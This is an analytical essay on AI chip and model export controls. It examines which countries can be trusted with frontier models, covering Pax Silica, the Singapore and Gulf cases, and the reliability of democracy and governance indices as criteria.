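The US government made a similar complaint when a company's limits applied to its own agencies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. That dispute was about uses rather than countries, but in both cases a private company judged what a government could be trusted with.

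Companies can reply that any business may choose its customers, and that they know more than officials about what their models can do. They can also act faster than legislators. This is a good defence of a company that refuses to sell something it considers dangerous, and it would be strange to force Anthropic to supply a foreign army. The defence becomes weaker as ordinary work depends more on frontier models that only a few companies sell.

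The lists also don't fully match the companies' stated reasons. Anthropic justified its ownership rule by the dangers of authoritarian control, yet it has supported users in the United Arab Emirates and, in the month it announced the rule, announced an investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Neither country is a democracy. Anthropic could answer that these states are American partners and do not compete with it to build frontier models. That may be a sensible reason to treat them differently from China, but it concerns rivalry between states more than authoritarian rule.

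## What can it mean to call a country trusted?

When officials call a country trusted, they may be making any of six judgements about it. Each is meant to prevent a different harm and needs different evidence.

| What the exporter believes about the country | Harm this guards against | What would be evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its government shares the exporter's strategic interests | A foreign army or intelligence service uses the model against the exporter or its allies | Defence agreements, joint operations, conduct in past crises |
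| It will not pass the model on | Diversion to an adversary or a terrorist group | Export laws, prosecutions of smugglers, imports that match local use, access for foreign inspectors |
| It can protect the weights | Theft by hackers or employees | Independent security tests, staff vetting, how quickly operators noticed past breaches |
| It regulates use competently | Fraud, cyberattacks and accidents caused by private users | A regulator with skilled staff and powers that it actually uses |
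| It will not turn the model on its own people | Repression, or a ruler nobody can remove | Courts that rule against the government, a free press, legal limits on surveillance, fair elections |
| It will stay this way | Any of these harms, years after delivery | Institutions that have outlasted changes of leader |

Whether a country shares the exporter's interests depends on who the exporter is. Washington and Beijing could study the same facts about Pakistan and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The quality of Pakistan's courts, by contrast, is the same whichever country is exporting.

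Protection against theft depends more on the company that stores the weights than on the country. Weights are less safe with a careless operator in Tokyo than with a careful one in São Paulo. The host government still matters, because it can help the operator catch spies or seize the weights itself.

Stability matters most for custody of the weights, because a government that holds them passes them on to whoever takes power next.

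### How the properties come apart

An ally can share most of Washington's interests and still disagree about export controls. The Netherlands was one of the 18 favoured partners in the 2025 diffusion rule, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister used the same trip to Washington to lobby against the Match Act, a bill that would let the United States restrict technology exports from other countries. The bill's supporters want to limit what ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, can sell and service in China, an important market for the company.

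A friendly government also cannot guarantee that companies operating there will obey the rules. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the German engineering company Bosch would pay a $36 million penalty for sending about $72 million of sensors and car software to China's Huawei and its affiliates without the required licences. Four months earlier the American company Applied Materials had agreed to pay $252 million for shipping chip-making equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. Germany and South Korea were both in the top tier in 2025, and the United States wrote the rule. Bosch reported itself, which suggests that a company in a well-run country may disclose its violations, but disclosure does little good once someone has copied a file of weights.

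Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) describes the United Arab Emirates (UAE), before its upgrade in July 2026, as a close US security partner that American rules formally treated as a serious diversion risk. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the UAE's government cooperated with Washington against Iran while its busy ports gave smugglers opportunities.

Switzerland is a stable democracy with strong courts, but it stays out of military alliances. It would rank high on a list of countries unlikely to repress their citizens, but lower on a list of countries that would side with the United States in a war.

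### Pax Silica and the other lists

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* reports that the first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In the non-binding declaration, they promised to encourage partnerships in fields ranging from minerals and energy to "frontier foundation models".

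Indian media presented the partnership as mainly about semiconductors, and some commentators called it a club that could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department has always described the partnership as more about AI than chips.

By June 2026 the members included India, the UAE, Qatar, Kazakhstan and the European Union, according to The National. An Indian news report, *भारत को 'AI किल स्विच' का डर नहीं*, describes the aim as an AI supply chain free of China, and names Chile, El Salvador and Panama among the countries about to join. Many of these countries have something the supply chain needs. Kazakhstan has minerals, Panama has its canal, and the Gulf states have energy and money. These are sensible reasons to invite a country, but they don't show that it would guard a frontier model well.

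Membership had reached 24 by September. Only 9 of the 18 partners in the 2025 top tier had joined in their own name. Canada and New Zealand had not, and France was represented only through the EU. Taiwan takes part without having signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

The table compares six countries on three lists. The last column shows whether BIS named each country as a diversion risk in its November 2026 chip rule.

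| Country | 2025 top tier | Pax Silica | 2026 diversion list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No | Yes, from the start | Yes |
| UAE | No | Yes | No, but most buyers need a licence under a separate provision |
| Switzerland | No | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | No, but buyers need a licence under older rules |

The diffusion rule put all six countries in its middle tier, although they have little in common. The 2026 lists separate them, but not by how safe they are overall. Switzerland is in no favoured group, yet an ordinary Swiss company can generally buy advanced chips without a licence. Kazakhstan is a Pax Silica partner, but its companies need a licence because it is also in Country Group D:1. Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* dates the licence requirements for parts of Central Asia to October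 2023.

India and Brazil are both large democracies, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted that both were outside the original Pax Silica group. India has since joined, and its companies face no general licence requirement for chips. Neither is true of Brazil, and the way the two countries choose their governments cannot explain the difference.

### Why Singapore could be a partner and a risk

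On 15 November 2026, Singapore and nine other countries signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco, and the next day BIS put Singapore on its diversion list. In the text printed by Tulsa Today, the signatories pledge to protect technologies whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage.

The declaration records what Singapore's government says it wants. BIS was judging what happens to chips after companies in Singapore buy them, which can turn out badly even if the government is sincere.

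According to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the chips never enter the country, because sellers record the sale in Singapore but ship them straight to their final destination. Singapore's customs officers therefore never see most of the chips recorded as sold there. This doesn't prove smuggling, since multinational companies often buy through a regional office.

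Chinese customers can also rent remote access to chips that stay outside China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Companies in Southeast Asia had believed that much of this business was legal. A country could therefore fully enforce its own laws and still undermine the purpose of US export controls.

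Singapore's record on enforcement is fairly good. In February 2025 it began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm, over possible false declarations about servers, and in June it let BIS officers inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents. It also charged three men with fraud after suspicions that Nvidia chips had reached the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In April 2025 it warned companies not to use the country to evade foreign controls on chips and AI, in an advisory that WorldECR (2025) calls unprecedented.

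The United States blacklisted Megaspeed the week after it issued the new rule, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. But Singapore's investigators received very little help from the American server maker Supermicro, says Josephine Teo, the country's minister for digital development, in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro in March 2026. Some of the risk that BIS attributes to Singapore may therefore begin with suppliers in California.

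Wong offered to facilitate further American checks but said that Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries" (The Standard, *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips*, 2026). The San Francisco text is compatible with this position, because its signatories promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" rather than to adopt Washington's.

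A licence requirement is also much milder than a ban. Head Topics reports that US officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, so Singaporean buyers can reasonably expect many approvals. Officials may want to examine a partner's orders one by one without meaning to refuse them.

The exemption for American-owned buyers is harder to defend. The Singaporean company Singtel needs a licence even though its AI computing service serves only Singapore, mainly public agencies and researchers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. The cases against Applied Materials and people associated with Supermicro give reason to doubt that an American connection prevents diversion.

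Singapore's strategic loyalties are also less settled than its signature might suggest. In September 2026 Teo told parliament that the government was considering an invitation to join China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to tell a dozen countries they would lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese body. The diversion list includes two of that body's founding members, Indonesia and Malaysia, but it also includes Thailand and Singapore, which were not founders, so BIS does not seem to have used the list simply to punish countries for joining.

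### The Gulf agreements

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and several of their neighbours. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS had seen Chinese companies using other countries to get items they could not buy directly. Much of the later concern was about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had worked with Huawei. In 2024 G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

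The Trump administration signed an AI cooperation framework with the UAE in May 2025 and negotiated a separate agreement with Saudi Arabia. That November, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to the UAE's G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. According to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

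At 40% of its peak speed, one GB300 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 35,000 of them could reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. They could also run thousands of copies of a one-terabyte model at once. Either company would have enough chips to train a frontier model, but would still need skilled researchers and good data.

The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". People familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg that the agreements included terms to prevent diversion to adversaries, but would not describe the conditions attached to the chips. G42 had promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei's equipment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its projects in the UAE.

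The terms that officials and companies have described all concern China. They may also have agreed on limits to what the Emirati or Saudi police can do with the chips, but residents cannot rely on unpublished limits.

**What has followed.** An approval lets a company buy chips but doesn't show that they have arrived. The clearest change since November 2025 has been in the UAE's legal status. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who in the UAE can now receive advanced chips without a licence:

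- government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Oracle.

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS has promised a decision within 30 days, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined". Saudi Arabia has received no comparable upgrade.

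G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. American ownership or headquarters would give US regulators more power over them, but their chips would still be within reach of the Emirati government.

The UAE's record of supporting the United States is an argument for the agreements. BIS cites the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury and years of cooperation against Iran and its allies. This support is better evidence of shared interests than a signature on a declaration, because the UAE risked retaliation from its neighbours. It is weak evidence of how the UAE would act in a conflict between the United States and China, its other large technology partner.

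The Gulf states also have capital and energy, which AI companies need. The UAE pledged in 2025 to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. That may be a good reason to make a deal, but wealth doesn't make a buyer a safe custodian. BIS blurs this distinction when it lists investment among its reasons for the upgrade.

The strongest argument for the agreements is that they keep China out. If Washington had refused to sell the chips, G42 could have stayed with Huawei, and the United States would have had no influence over its data centres. The offer of American chips helped persuade G42 to change suppliers, which was a real concession. Some national security officials in the Trump administration remained worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing, so the benefit depends on inspectors continuing to check.

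The case against the agreements is that they put a large amount of AI capacity in countries whose people cannot vote out their rulers. G42 is formally separate from the state, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a member of its ruling family. The company also has a subsidiary working on a national genomics project. If the ruling family asked G42 to help its security services, Sheikh Tahnoon would have a role in both making the request and answering it.

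BIS's explanation of the upgrade covers Iran, trade, investment and smuggling, but not how the UAE treats its residents. Emirati agencies can now also receive some goods in the "crime control" category without a licence. That category exists partly to keep police equipment from governments that abuse human rights.

The Gulf agreements are reasonable if the aim is to win a partner away from China, but they offer residents almost no protection. Defenders can reply that a government determined to watch its population could buy Chinese systems anyway, and that American companies will run many of the new data centres. But American companies cannot refuse service on chips that a government owns or weights that it holds, so the agreements would be a poor basis for giving either Gulf government custody of a frontier model.

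### The cost of getting it wrong

An exporter can err by trusting an unsafe state or by excluding a safe one. It cannot entirely avoid both errors, because it never knows for certain whether a state is safe.

Let p be the probability that a state is unsafe, L the loss from trusting an unsafe state, and C the loss from excluding a safe one. The expected loss is p × L from trusting the state and (1 − p) × C from excluding it. Exclusion is therefore better when p is greater than C ÷ (C + L).

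Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving weights to an unsafe state does 99 times as much harm as withholding them from a safe one. The exporter should then refuse any state with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. Hosted access does less damage because the provider can end it, so the ratio might be only four to one. The exporter should then grant hosted access to states with up to a 20% chance of being unsafe. A country with a 10% chance should therefore get hosted access but not the weights, and a single list of trusted countries cannot make that distinction.

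The formula adds up losses that fall on different people, while the companies that sold the chips keep the revenue. If the United States wrongly trusts a government, the first to suffer may be that government's dissidents, or people in a neighbouring country whose power grid it attacks. If someone leaks the weights, anyone could be harmed.

If the United States wrongly excludes a country, its patients, researchers and businesses have to use worse models, and American suppliers lose customers. Wrongly requiring a licence is a smaller error of the same kind. Singtel expects the November rule to have minimal effect, partly because it has already installed 4 of the 6 megawatts planned for its AI service. A start-up that has not yet bought its chips is in a weaker position.

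Officials can expect blame if a country they approved leaks a model, but nobody will trace a missed diagnosis in Nairobi to a licence they refused. This probably makes them too cautious, except where a foreign government can offer something valuable in return. The UAE could offer military help and a $1.4 trillion investment pledge, whereas a poor democracy with no ports, minerals or sovereign wealth fund has little to bargain with, however safe a recipient it would be.

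## Can democracy scores separate safe governments from unsafe ones?

An export official who wants to avoid judging foreign governments personally could use a published democracy score. Widely used scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden; Freedom House, an American non-profit; and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm in the same group as The Economist. These organisations rate elections, courts, the press and civil liberties, but not how well a country would guard model weights.

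### How the scores are made

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how much a government tries to censor the media, rather than how democratic a country is. Typically, five or more experts answer each question for each country, choosing from a fixed set of answers. For example, they rate whether an election was free and fair on a scale from 0, for a fundamentally flawed election, to 4, for one with only minor, largely unintentional errors.

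Some experts are stricter than others, so a simple average would depend on who answered. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that V-Dem's statistical model estimates how strict each expert is and gives less weight to those whose ratings often move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. When experts disagree, the model produces a wider range of plausible values, and V-Dem carries this uncertainty through to the final score.

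V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: the share of citizens who can vote, whether officials are elected, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. V-Dem multiplies the components, separately adds them, and averages the two results. Multiplication heavily penalises a very low score on any component, so a free press cannot fully compensate for sham elections. The Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral index with a liberal component, which covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the power of courts and the legislature to restrain the government.

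Freedom House relies more on discussion. Outside analysts draft the scores and advisers review them, but Freedom House staff make the final decisions. Countries can earn up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and Freedom House labels them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. According to Freedom House (2025), an "electoral democracy" needs at least 20 points for political rights, including at least 7 for its electoral process, and at least 30 points for civil liberties.

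EIU scores countries out of 10. Its five categories, listed in Our World in Data's *Democracy Index*, are elections, participation, civil liberties, political culture and the functioning of government. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026), a country scoring above 8 is a full democracy, between 6 and 8 a flawed democracy, between 4 and 6 a hybrid regime, and below 4 an authoritarian regime. Neither EIU nor Freedom House publishes a margin of error for each country, which makes it harder to tell whether a small difference in scores is meaningful.

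### V-Dem's four regime types

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use V-Dem's data to sort 179 countries into four types:

- **Closed autocracies**, such as China, do not let citizens choose the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections.
- **Electoral autocracies** hold multiparty elections, but these are not free and fair enough, or people lack the freedoms that would make them meaningful.
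- **Electoral democracies** hold multiparty elections that are free and fair, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association.
- **Liberal democracies** also have courts and legislatures that restrain the government, protection for civil liberties, and equality before the law.

To count as a democracy under the rule, a country must hold multiparty elections, pass a test of free and fair elections, and score above 0.50 on the Electoral Democracy Index. Liberal democracy, the top category, has further minimum requirements, including one for access to justice. Canada is therefore classed as an electoral democracy and Taiwan as a liberal one, even though Canada scores higher on the Liberal Democracy Index (0.74 against 0.70).

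V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not this sorting of countries. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints arbitrary and say that countries on either side of a breakpoint may be quite similar.

Of the 18 partners in the top tier of the 2025 diffusion rule, 16 are classed as liberal democracies for 2025, and the other two, Britain and Canada, as electoral democracies near the upper boundary. But another 15 liberal democracies, including Switzerland, Estonia and Uruguay, were not on the list. An exporter that accepted only liberal democracies would have to add those 15 and drop Britain and Canada. It would also have to exclude the United States, which ceased to be classed as a liberal democracy in 2025.

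### Scores for contested recipients

The table gives V-Dem's scores for seven countries whose access to chips or models is or could be disputed. It includes the United States for comparison. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. The scores are as of 31 December 2025, so they do not reflect later elections.

| Country | Electoral democracy | Liberal component | Liberal democracy | Type |
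|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.78 (0.054) | 0.91 | 0.70 | Electoral democracy |
| Israel | 0.69 (0.059) | 0.85 | 0.59 | Electoral democracy |
| United States | 0.74 (0.052) | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Singapore | 0.43 (0.051) | 0.77 | 0.36 | Electoral autocracy |
| Hungary | 0.42 (0.052) | 0.67 | 0.32 | Electoral autocracy |
| India | 0.38 (0.046) | 0.58 | 0.26 | Electoral autocracy |
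| Türkiye | 0.29 (0.032) | 0.23 | 0.11 | Electoral autocracy |
| UAE | 0.10 (0.017) | 0.26 | 0.08 | Closed autocracy |

Singapore and Türkiye are both electoral autocracies, but Singapore's liberal component score is more than three times Türkiye's. It is also slightly higher than the American score, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Someone worried that police will misuse a model might care more about this column than about the regime type.

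V-Dem, EIU and Freedom House agree about the most and least democratic countries but disagree about several in the middle. For 2024, V-Dem classified India, Hungary and Singapore as electoral autocracies, while EIU called all three flawed democracies and Freedom House rated them Partly Free. An exporter that supplied only democracies would therefore supply India, a country of 1.4 billion people, if it used EIU's index but not if it used V-Dem's.

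The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes such differences to the periods the indices cover, their methods and the subjective judgements of their experts. EIU counts how well a government functions, which probably raises Singapore's score. Government functioning may be reasonable to include in a general index, but it makes the score less useful for judging whether voters can remove their rulers.

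### The country just above the line

Suppose an exporter gives custody of weights only to countries that score above 0.50. A country scores 0.53 with a standard error, or typical measurement error, of 0.04, which puts it three-quarters of a standard error above the cutoff. Under a normal distribution (a bell curve), there is about a 23% chance that its true value is below 0.50.

Whether 23% is acceptable depends on what the country would receive. Under the invented losses used earlier, the highest acceptable chance that a recipient is unsafe was 1% for weights and 20% for hosted access. Even if every country with a true score below 0.50 were unsafe and every country above it safe, a recipient would need a measured score of about 0.59 for weights and 0.534 for hosted access. The country with 0.53 would qualify for neither, though it would only narrowly miss hosted access.

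V-Dem's actual errors near the line are larger. Mongolia scores 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.064, which gives a 27% chance that its true value is below 0.50. Fiji scores 0.51 with the same standard deviation, so its chance of being below 0.50 is 44%. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) raised Fiji from Partly Free to Free, citing a peaceful change of government and more independent courts. Its analysts may be right, but an official who saw only the word "Free" would not know that Fiji's V-Dem score is close to the cutoff for an autocracy.

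Nord and colleagues place countries near the line between democracy and autocracy in a "grey zone". They count 87 democracies but say the true number could be from 74 to 95. Countries in the zone can cross the line quickly. Democracy Without Borders listed Albania and Mexico among the doubtful democracies in the previous year's V-Dem report, and Guyana, Mauritius and Mongolia among the doubtful autocracies. All five had changed sides by the 2026 report. V-Dem found a significant improvement in Mauritius, so some of this change was real, but V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year as it improves its methods and recruits more experts.

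A buffer zone would make a country's status more stable. The exporter could admit a country only if it scored above 0.55 and remove it only if it fell below 0.45. A trusted country with a true value of 0.53 and a standard error of 0.04 has a 23% chance of scoring below 0.50 in a given year, but only about a 2% chance of scoring below 0.45. However, if its true value fell to 0.47, it would still have a 69% chance of remaining trusted.

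A government could also remove a country only if its scores justified removal two years in a row. This would cut the chance of wrongly removing a country from 23% to about 5% if the errors in the two years were independent. The actual chance would be between 5% and 23%, because many of the same experts rate the country each year and V-Dem updates questions about the conduct of elections only when there is an election, so the errors are not independent.

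Waiting two years before granting a country custody of model weights makes sense, since nobody can reliably take the weights back. Waiting two years before suspending a country is more dangerous, because scores can fall sharply within a year. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index in a single year, a drop several times larger than the measurement error. An exporter could therefore require two years of good scores for admission but review a country after one bad score.

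### Are the experts too gloomy?

Nord and colleagues report that democracy for the average person in the world has returned to its 1978 level. That figure is weighted by population, so India and the United States count far more than small countries. The simple average across countries on the Liberal Democracy Index barely moved in 2025, falling from 0.374 to 0.372. The average in EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) rose slightly, and the report suggests that the long decline is ending everywhere except the United States.

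Some political scientists doubt that even the modest decline of the past decade is real. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng defend their earlier finding that measures requiring little judgement show almost no global decline. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Of 234 leaders who reached their term limits between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to stay on and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. Governments are jailing more journalists, but fewer journalists are being murdered.

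Little and Meng suggest that years of alarming news may have led experts to give harsher scores. This would be hard to detect with V-Dem's model, which adjusts experts' scores by comparing them with one another. If all of a country's experts became harsher at once, the drop in their scores would look like a real decline in democracy.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, concede that the model could miss a general shift toward pessimism among experts, but doubt that one has occurred. Such a shift should lower scores almost everywhere, yet between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. Pessimistic experts might also lower their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed an earlier score on any of the questions examined since 2019, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic.

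They also argue that facts about elections miss the way many leaders now weaken democracy, by pressuring courts and the press while leaving the voting intact. Even apparently factual measures involve judgement. In one election dataset that Little and Meng use, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average.

Little and Meng reply that none of these tests directly measures the bias they describe. They also ask why leaders who have supposedly weakened their opponents' rights don't stay in power longer. The question is a good one, but a leader can do considerable damage before losing an election.

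Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later tested the bias more directly with an experiment in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, while the rest rated their own country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group's average rating was 0.31 and the second group's was 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant.

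The researchers also asked experts whether local restaurants had improved. Those who had just thought about global democracy were significantly less positive, rating the trend at 0.63 instead of 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep a general mood out of their own field. That may be true, but the confidence interval for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so that effect could be as large as the one for restaurants. Answering one survey question is also a weak test of how ten years of bad news would affect experts.

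More reassuringly, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that experts who code for V-Dem are no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts in the same survey. On balance, a large bias seems unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Even a small bias could matter to an exporter that sorts countries by a fixed cutoff. If every expert scored slightly more harshly, the ranking of countries would stay the same, but those just above the cutoff would fall below it. A uniform drop of 0.02 on the Electoral Democracy Index would reclassify Malaysia, Nigeria, Fiji and Honduras as autocracies.

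Little and Meng warn against using their index to score individual countries, so their indicators cannot replace the experts. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try a compromise in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, using observable facts to predict the scores experts would give. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends tracking specific events, such as a leader's anti-democratic statements. Officials can investigate such events, and the accused government can respond to them.

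### Does regime type predict leaks or misuse?

Even a perfectly accurate democracy score would be useful only if it predicted the harms an exporter wants to prevent. It would probably predict repression best, because independent courts and a free press make it harder for police to use a model against the population without anyone objecting. Beraja and colleagues' study of surveillance imports is consistent with this, since it found that elections deteriorated only in the weak democracies and autocracies.

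The scores are less useful for predicting whether a government will harm foreigners. V-Dem's experts mostly rate how a government treats people under its rule, and a government that respects its own voters may still use a model to attack another country's power grid. Whether it would attack the exporter depends more on alliances and interests than on the quality of its elections.

There is even less reason to expect a close connection between democracy scores and theft or diversion. The companies penalised in 2026 for unlicensed shipments to China operated in Germany, South Korea and the United States, all democracies. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea then used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British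 hospitals. The United States is a democracy with one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, yet it lost control of files as easy to copy as model weights.

An autocracy might guard weights well, because it can watch employees closely, stop them from travelling and punish leaks severely. But the same controls would make it hard for outsiders to learn of a theft, and the government's own security services might be the users the exporter fears most.

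Counting past leaks would not show whether democracy scores separate safe governments from unsafe ones. Democracies have many of the leading AI developers, so they have more valuable secrets to lose, and their journalists are freer to report leaks. A fair comparison would require knowing how many valuable secrets each country held and how many leaks went unreported.

Even if democracies are less likely than autocracies to let model weights leak, the difference might be too small to affect an exporter's decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of democracies and 6% of autocracies would let the weights leak. An exporter willing to accept a 1% risk should refuse both groups, and one willing to accept 10% should supply both. Regime type would matter only if the acceptable risk lay between 2% and 6%. The exporter would probably learn more by inspecting the data centre.

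### When a low score carries a penalty

Governments already dislike bad democracy scores, but they would have much more reason to fight them if a drop of a few hundredths cut off their companies' access to frontier models. No export licence yet depends on these scores, so the consequences are largely conjecture.

Knutsen and colleagues give an example of how cheating might develop. Researchers looked for election fraud by studying the digits in official results, on the theory that officials who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits, such as zero. Once the test was public, dishonest officials could defeat it by choosing digits at random. A government that knew V-Dem's questions could likewise improve whatever experts were most likely to notice, perhaps by passing a law protecting press freedom and then not enforcing it.

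Because V-Dem reassesses the conduct of elections only in election years, a government could also hold a reasonably clean vote and keep most of the credit until the next one. Its scores for censorship and judicial independence could still fall in the meantime, so this tactic would only partly work.

Some apparent improvements in democracy could help a dictator stay in power. Little and Meng note that autocracies with parties and legislatures look more democratic than one-man rule but also tend to last longer. An export rule that rewarded such institutions might strengthen the kind of regime that Amodei fears nobody could ever remove.

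Governments could also put pressure on the people who produce the scores. At V-Dem, 61% of experts were born in or live in the main country they rate. Local knowledge makes their ratings better, but an expert living under a harsh government might hesitate to give it a low rating that could block its access to a valuable technology. Bribing one expert would achieve little, because several people rate each question and V-Dem's statistical model can give less weight to an outlier. Frightening most of a country's experts into giving higher ratings could work, and their similar answers might look like real agreement.

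At Freedom House, a lobbyist could concentrate on the staff, who have the final say. Freedom House takes no government money for its annual report, which protects it from one source of pressure. But the donors it thanks in the 2026 edition include Google and Meta, which both develop AI models. Freedom House says it is committed to editorial independence, and there is no sign that either company has influenced a rating. If export controls relied on the ratings, though, Google would be helping to fund the organisation that determined where it could sell its best models.

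The exporting government would be under pressure too. The United States ranks 51st on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, just below Slovakia. An administration in Washington would be reluctant to tell Hungary or India that V-Dem's judgement settled the matter while disputing its assessment of America. It could choose a more flattering index or change the cutoff, but foreign governments would then have good reason to regard the score as an excuse.

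An exporter could reduce the incentive to cheat by using several indices and having a low score trigger an inquiry instead of an automatic ban, because no single score would then be worth corrupting. But officials would regain much of the discretion that a published score was supposed to remove.

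## What does a country's quality of regulation show?

Democracy scores mainly describe how citizens choose and restrain their rulers. An exporter also needs to know whether a government can do what it promises, such as catching smugglers or protecting a data centre from spies. The World Bank's Regulatory Quality indicator measures only how well people think a government makes and applies rules that help private companies grow, so it helps an exporter less than its name suggests.

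### How the World Bank makes the indicator

Regulatory Quality is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover more than 200 economies. The other five are voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that the World Bank combines 35 existing sources instead of collecting new data. Of these, 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments. The Bank lists 16 sources for Regulatory Quality, including the Heritage Foundation's ratings of investment freedom and the Bank's own surveys of managers. Commercial data providers supply 37% of the observations for this indicator, more than any other type of source.

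The Bank converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, then averages the answers within each source so that a source with many questions doesn't count extra. A statistical model treats each source as a flawed measurement of the same hidden quantity:

source's score = α + β × (true quality + error)

The numbers α and β correct for sources that score generously or keep their scores close together. The model gives more weight to sources with smaller errors, and it estimates those errors largely from how well the sources agree with one another. Like V-Dem's model, it could therefore miss a false impression that several raters share. GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, which summarizes an early dispute with critics, includes this complaint.

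The standard deviation of a country's estimate is 1 ÷ √(1 + the sum of 1/σ² over its sources), where σ is a source's typical error. The World Bank reports a margin of 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. According to the Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a typical country has about nine sources, and a country with one source has a margin about twice as wide as a country with five. The formula gives that ratio if 1/σ² is about 3 for each source. With nine such sources, the standard deviation would be 0.19 and the margin about 0.31 either way, on a scale that runs from roughly −2.5 to 2.5.

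Until December 2025, the Bank fixed the world average at zero every year, so a country could fall below a fixed cutoff just because other countries had improved. The Bank now lets the average move and also publishes scores from 0 to 100. A country would score 0 if every globally representative source gave it the worst possible mark, and 100 if they all gave it the best. In the same revision, the Bank dropped sources produced by a single national government, including a US State Department report on human trafficking. This gives an exporting government less chance to influence the scores it might use to judge other countries.

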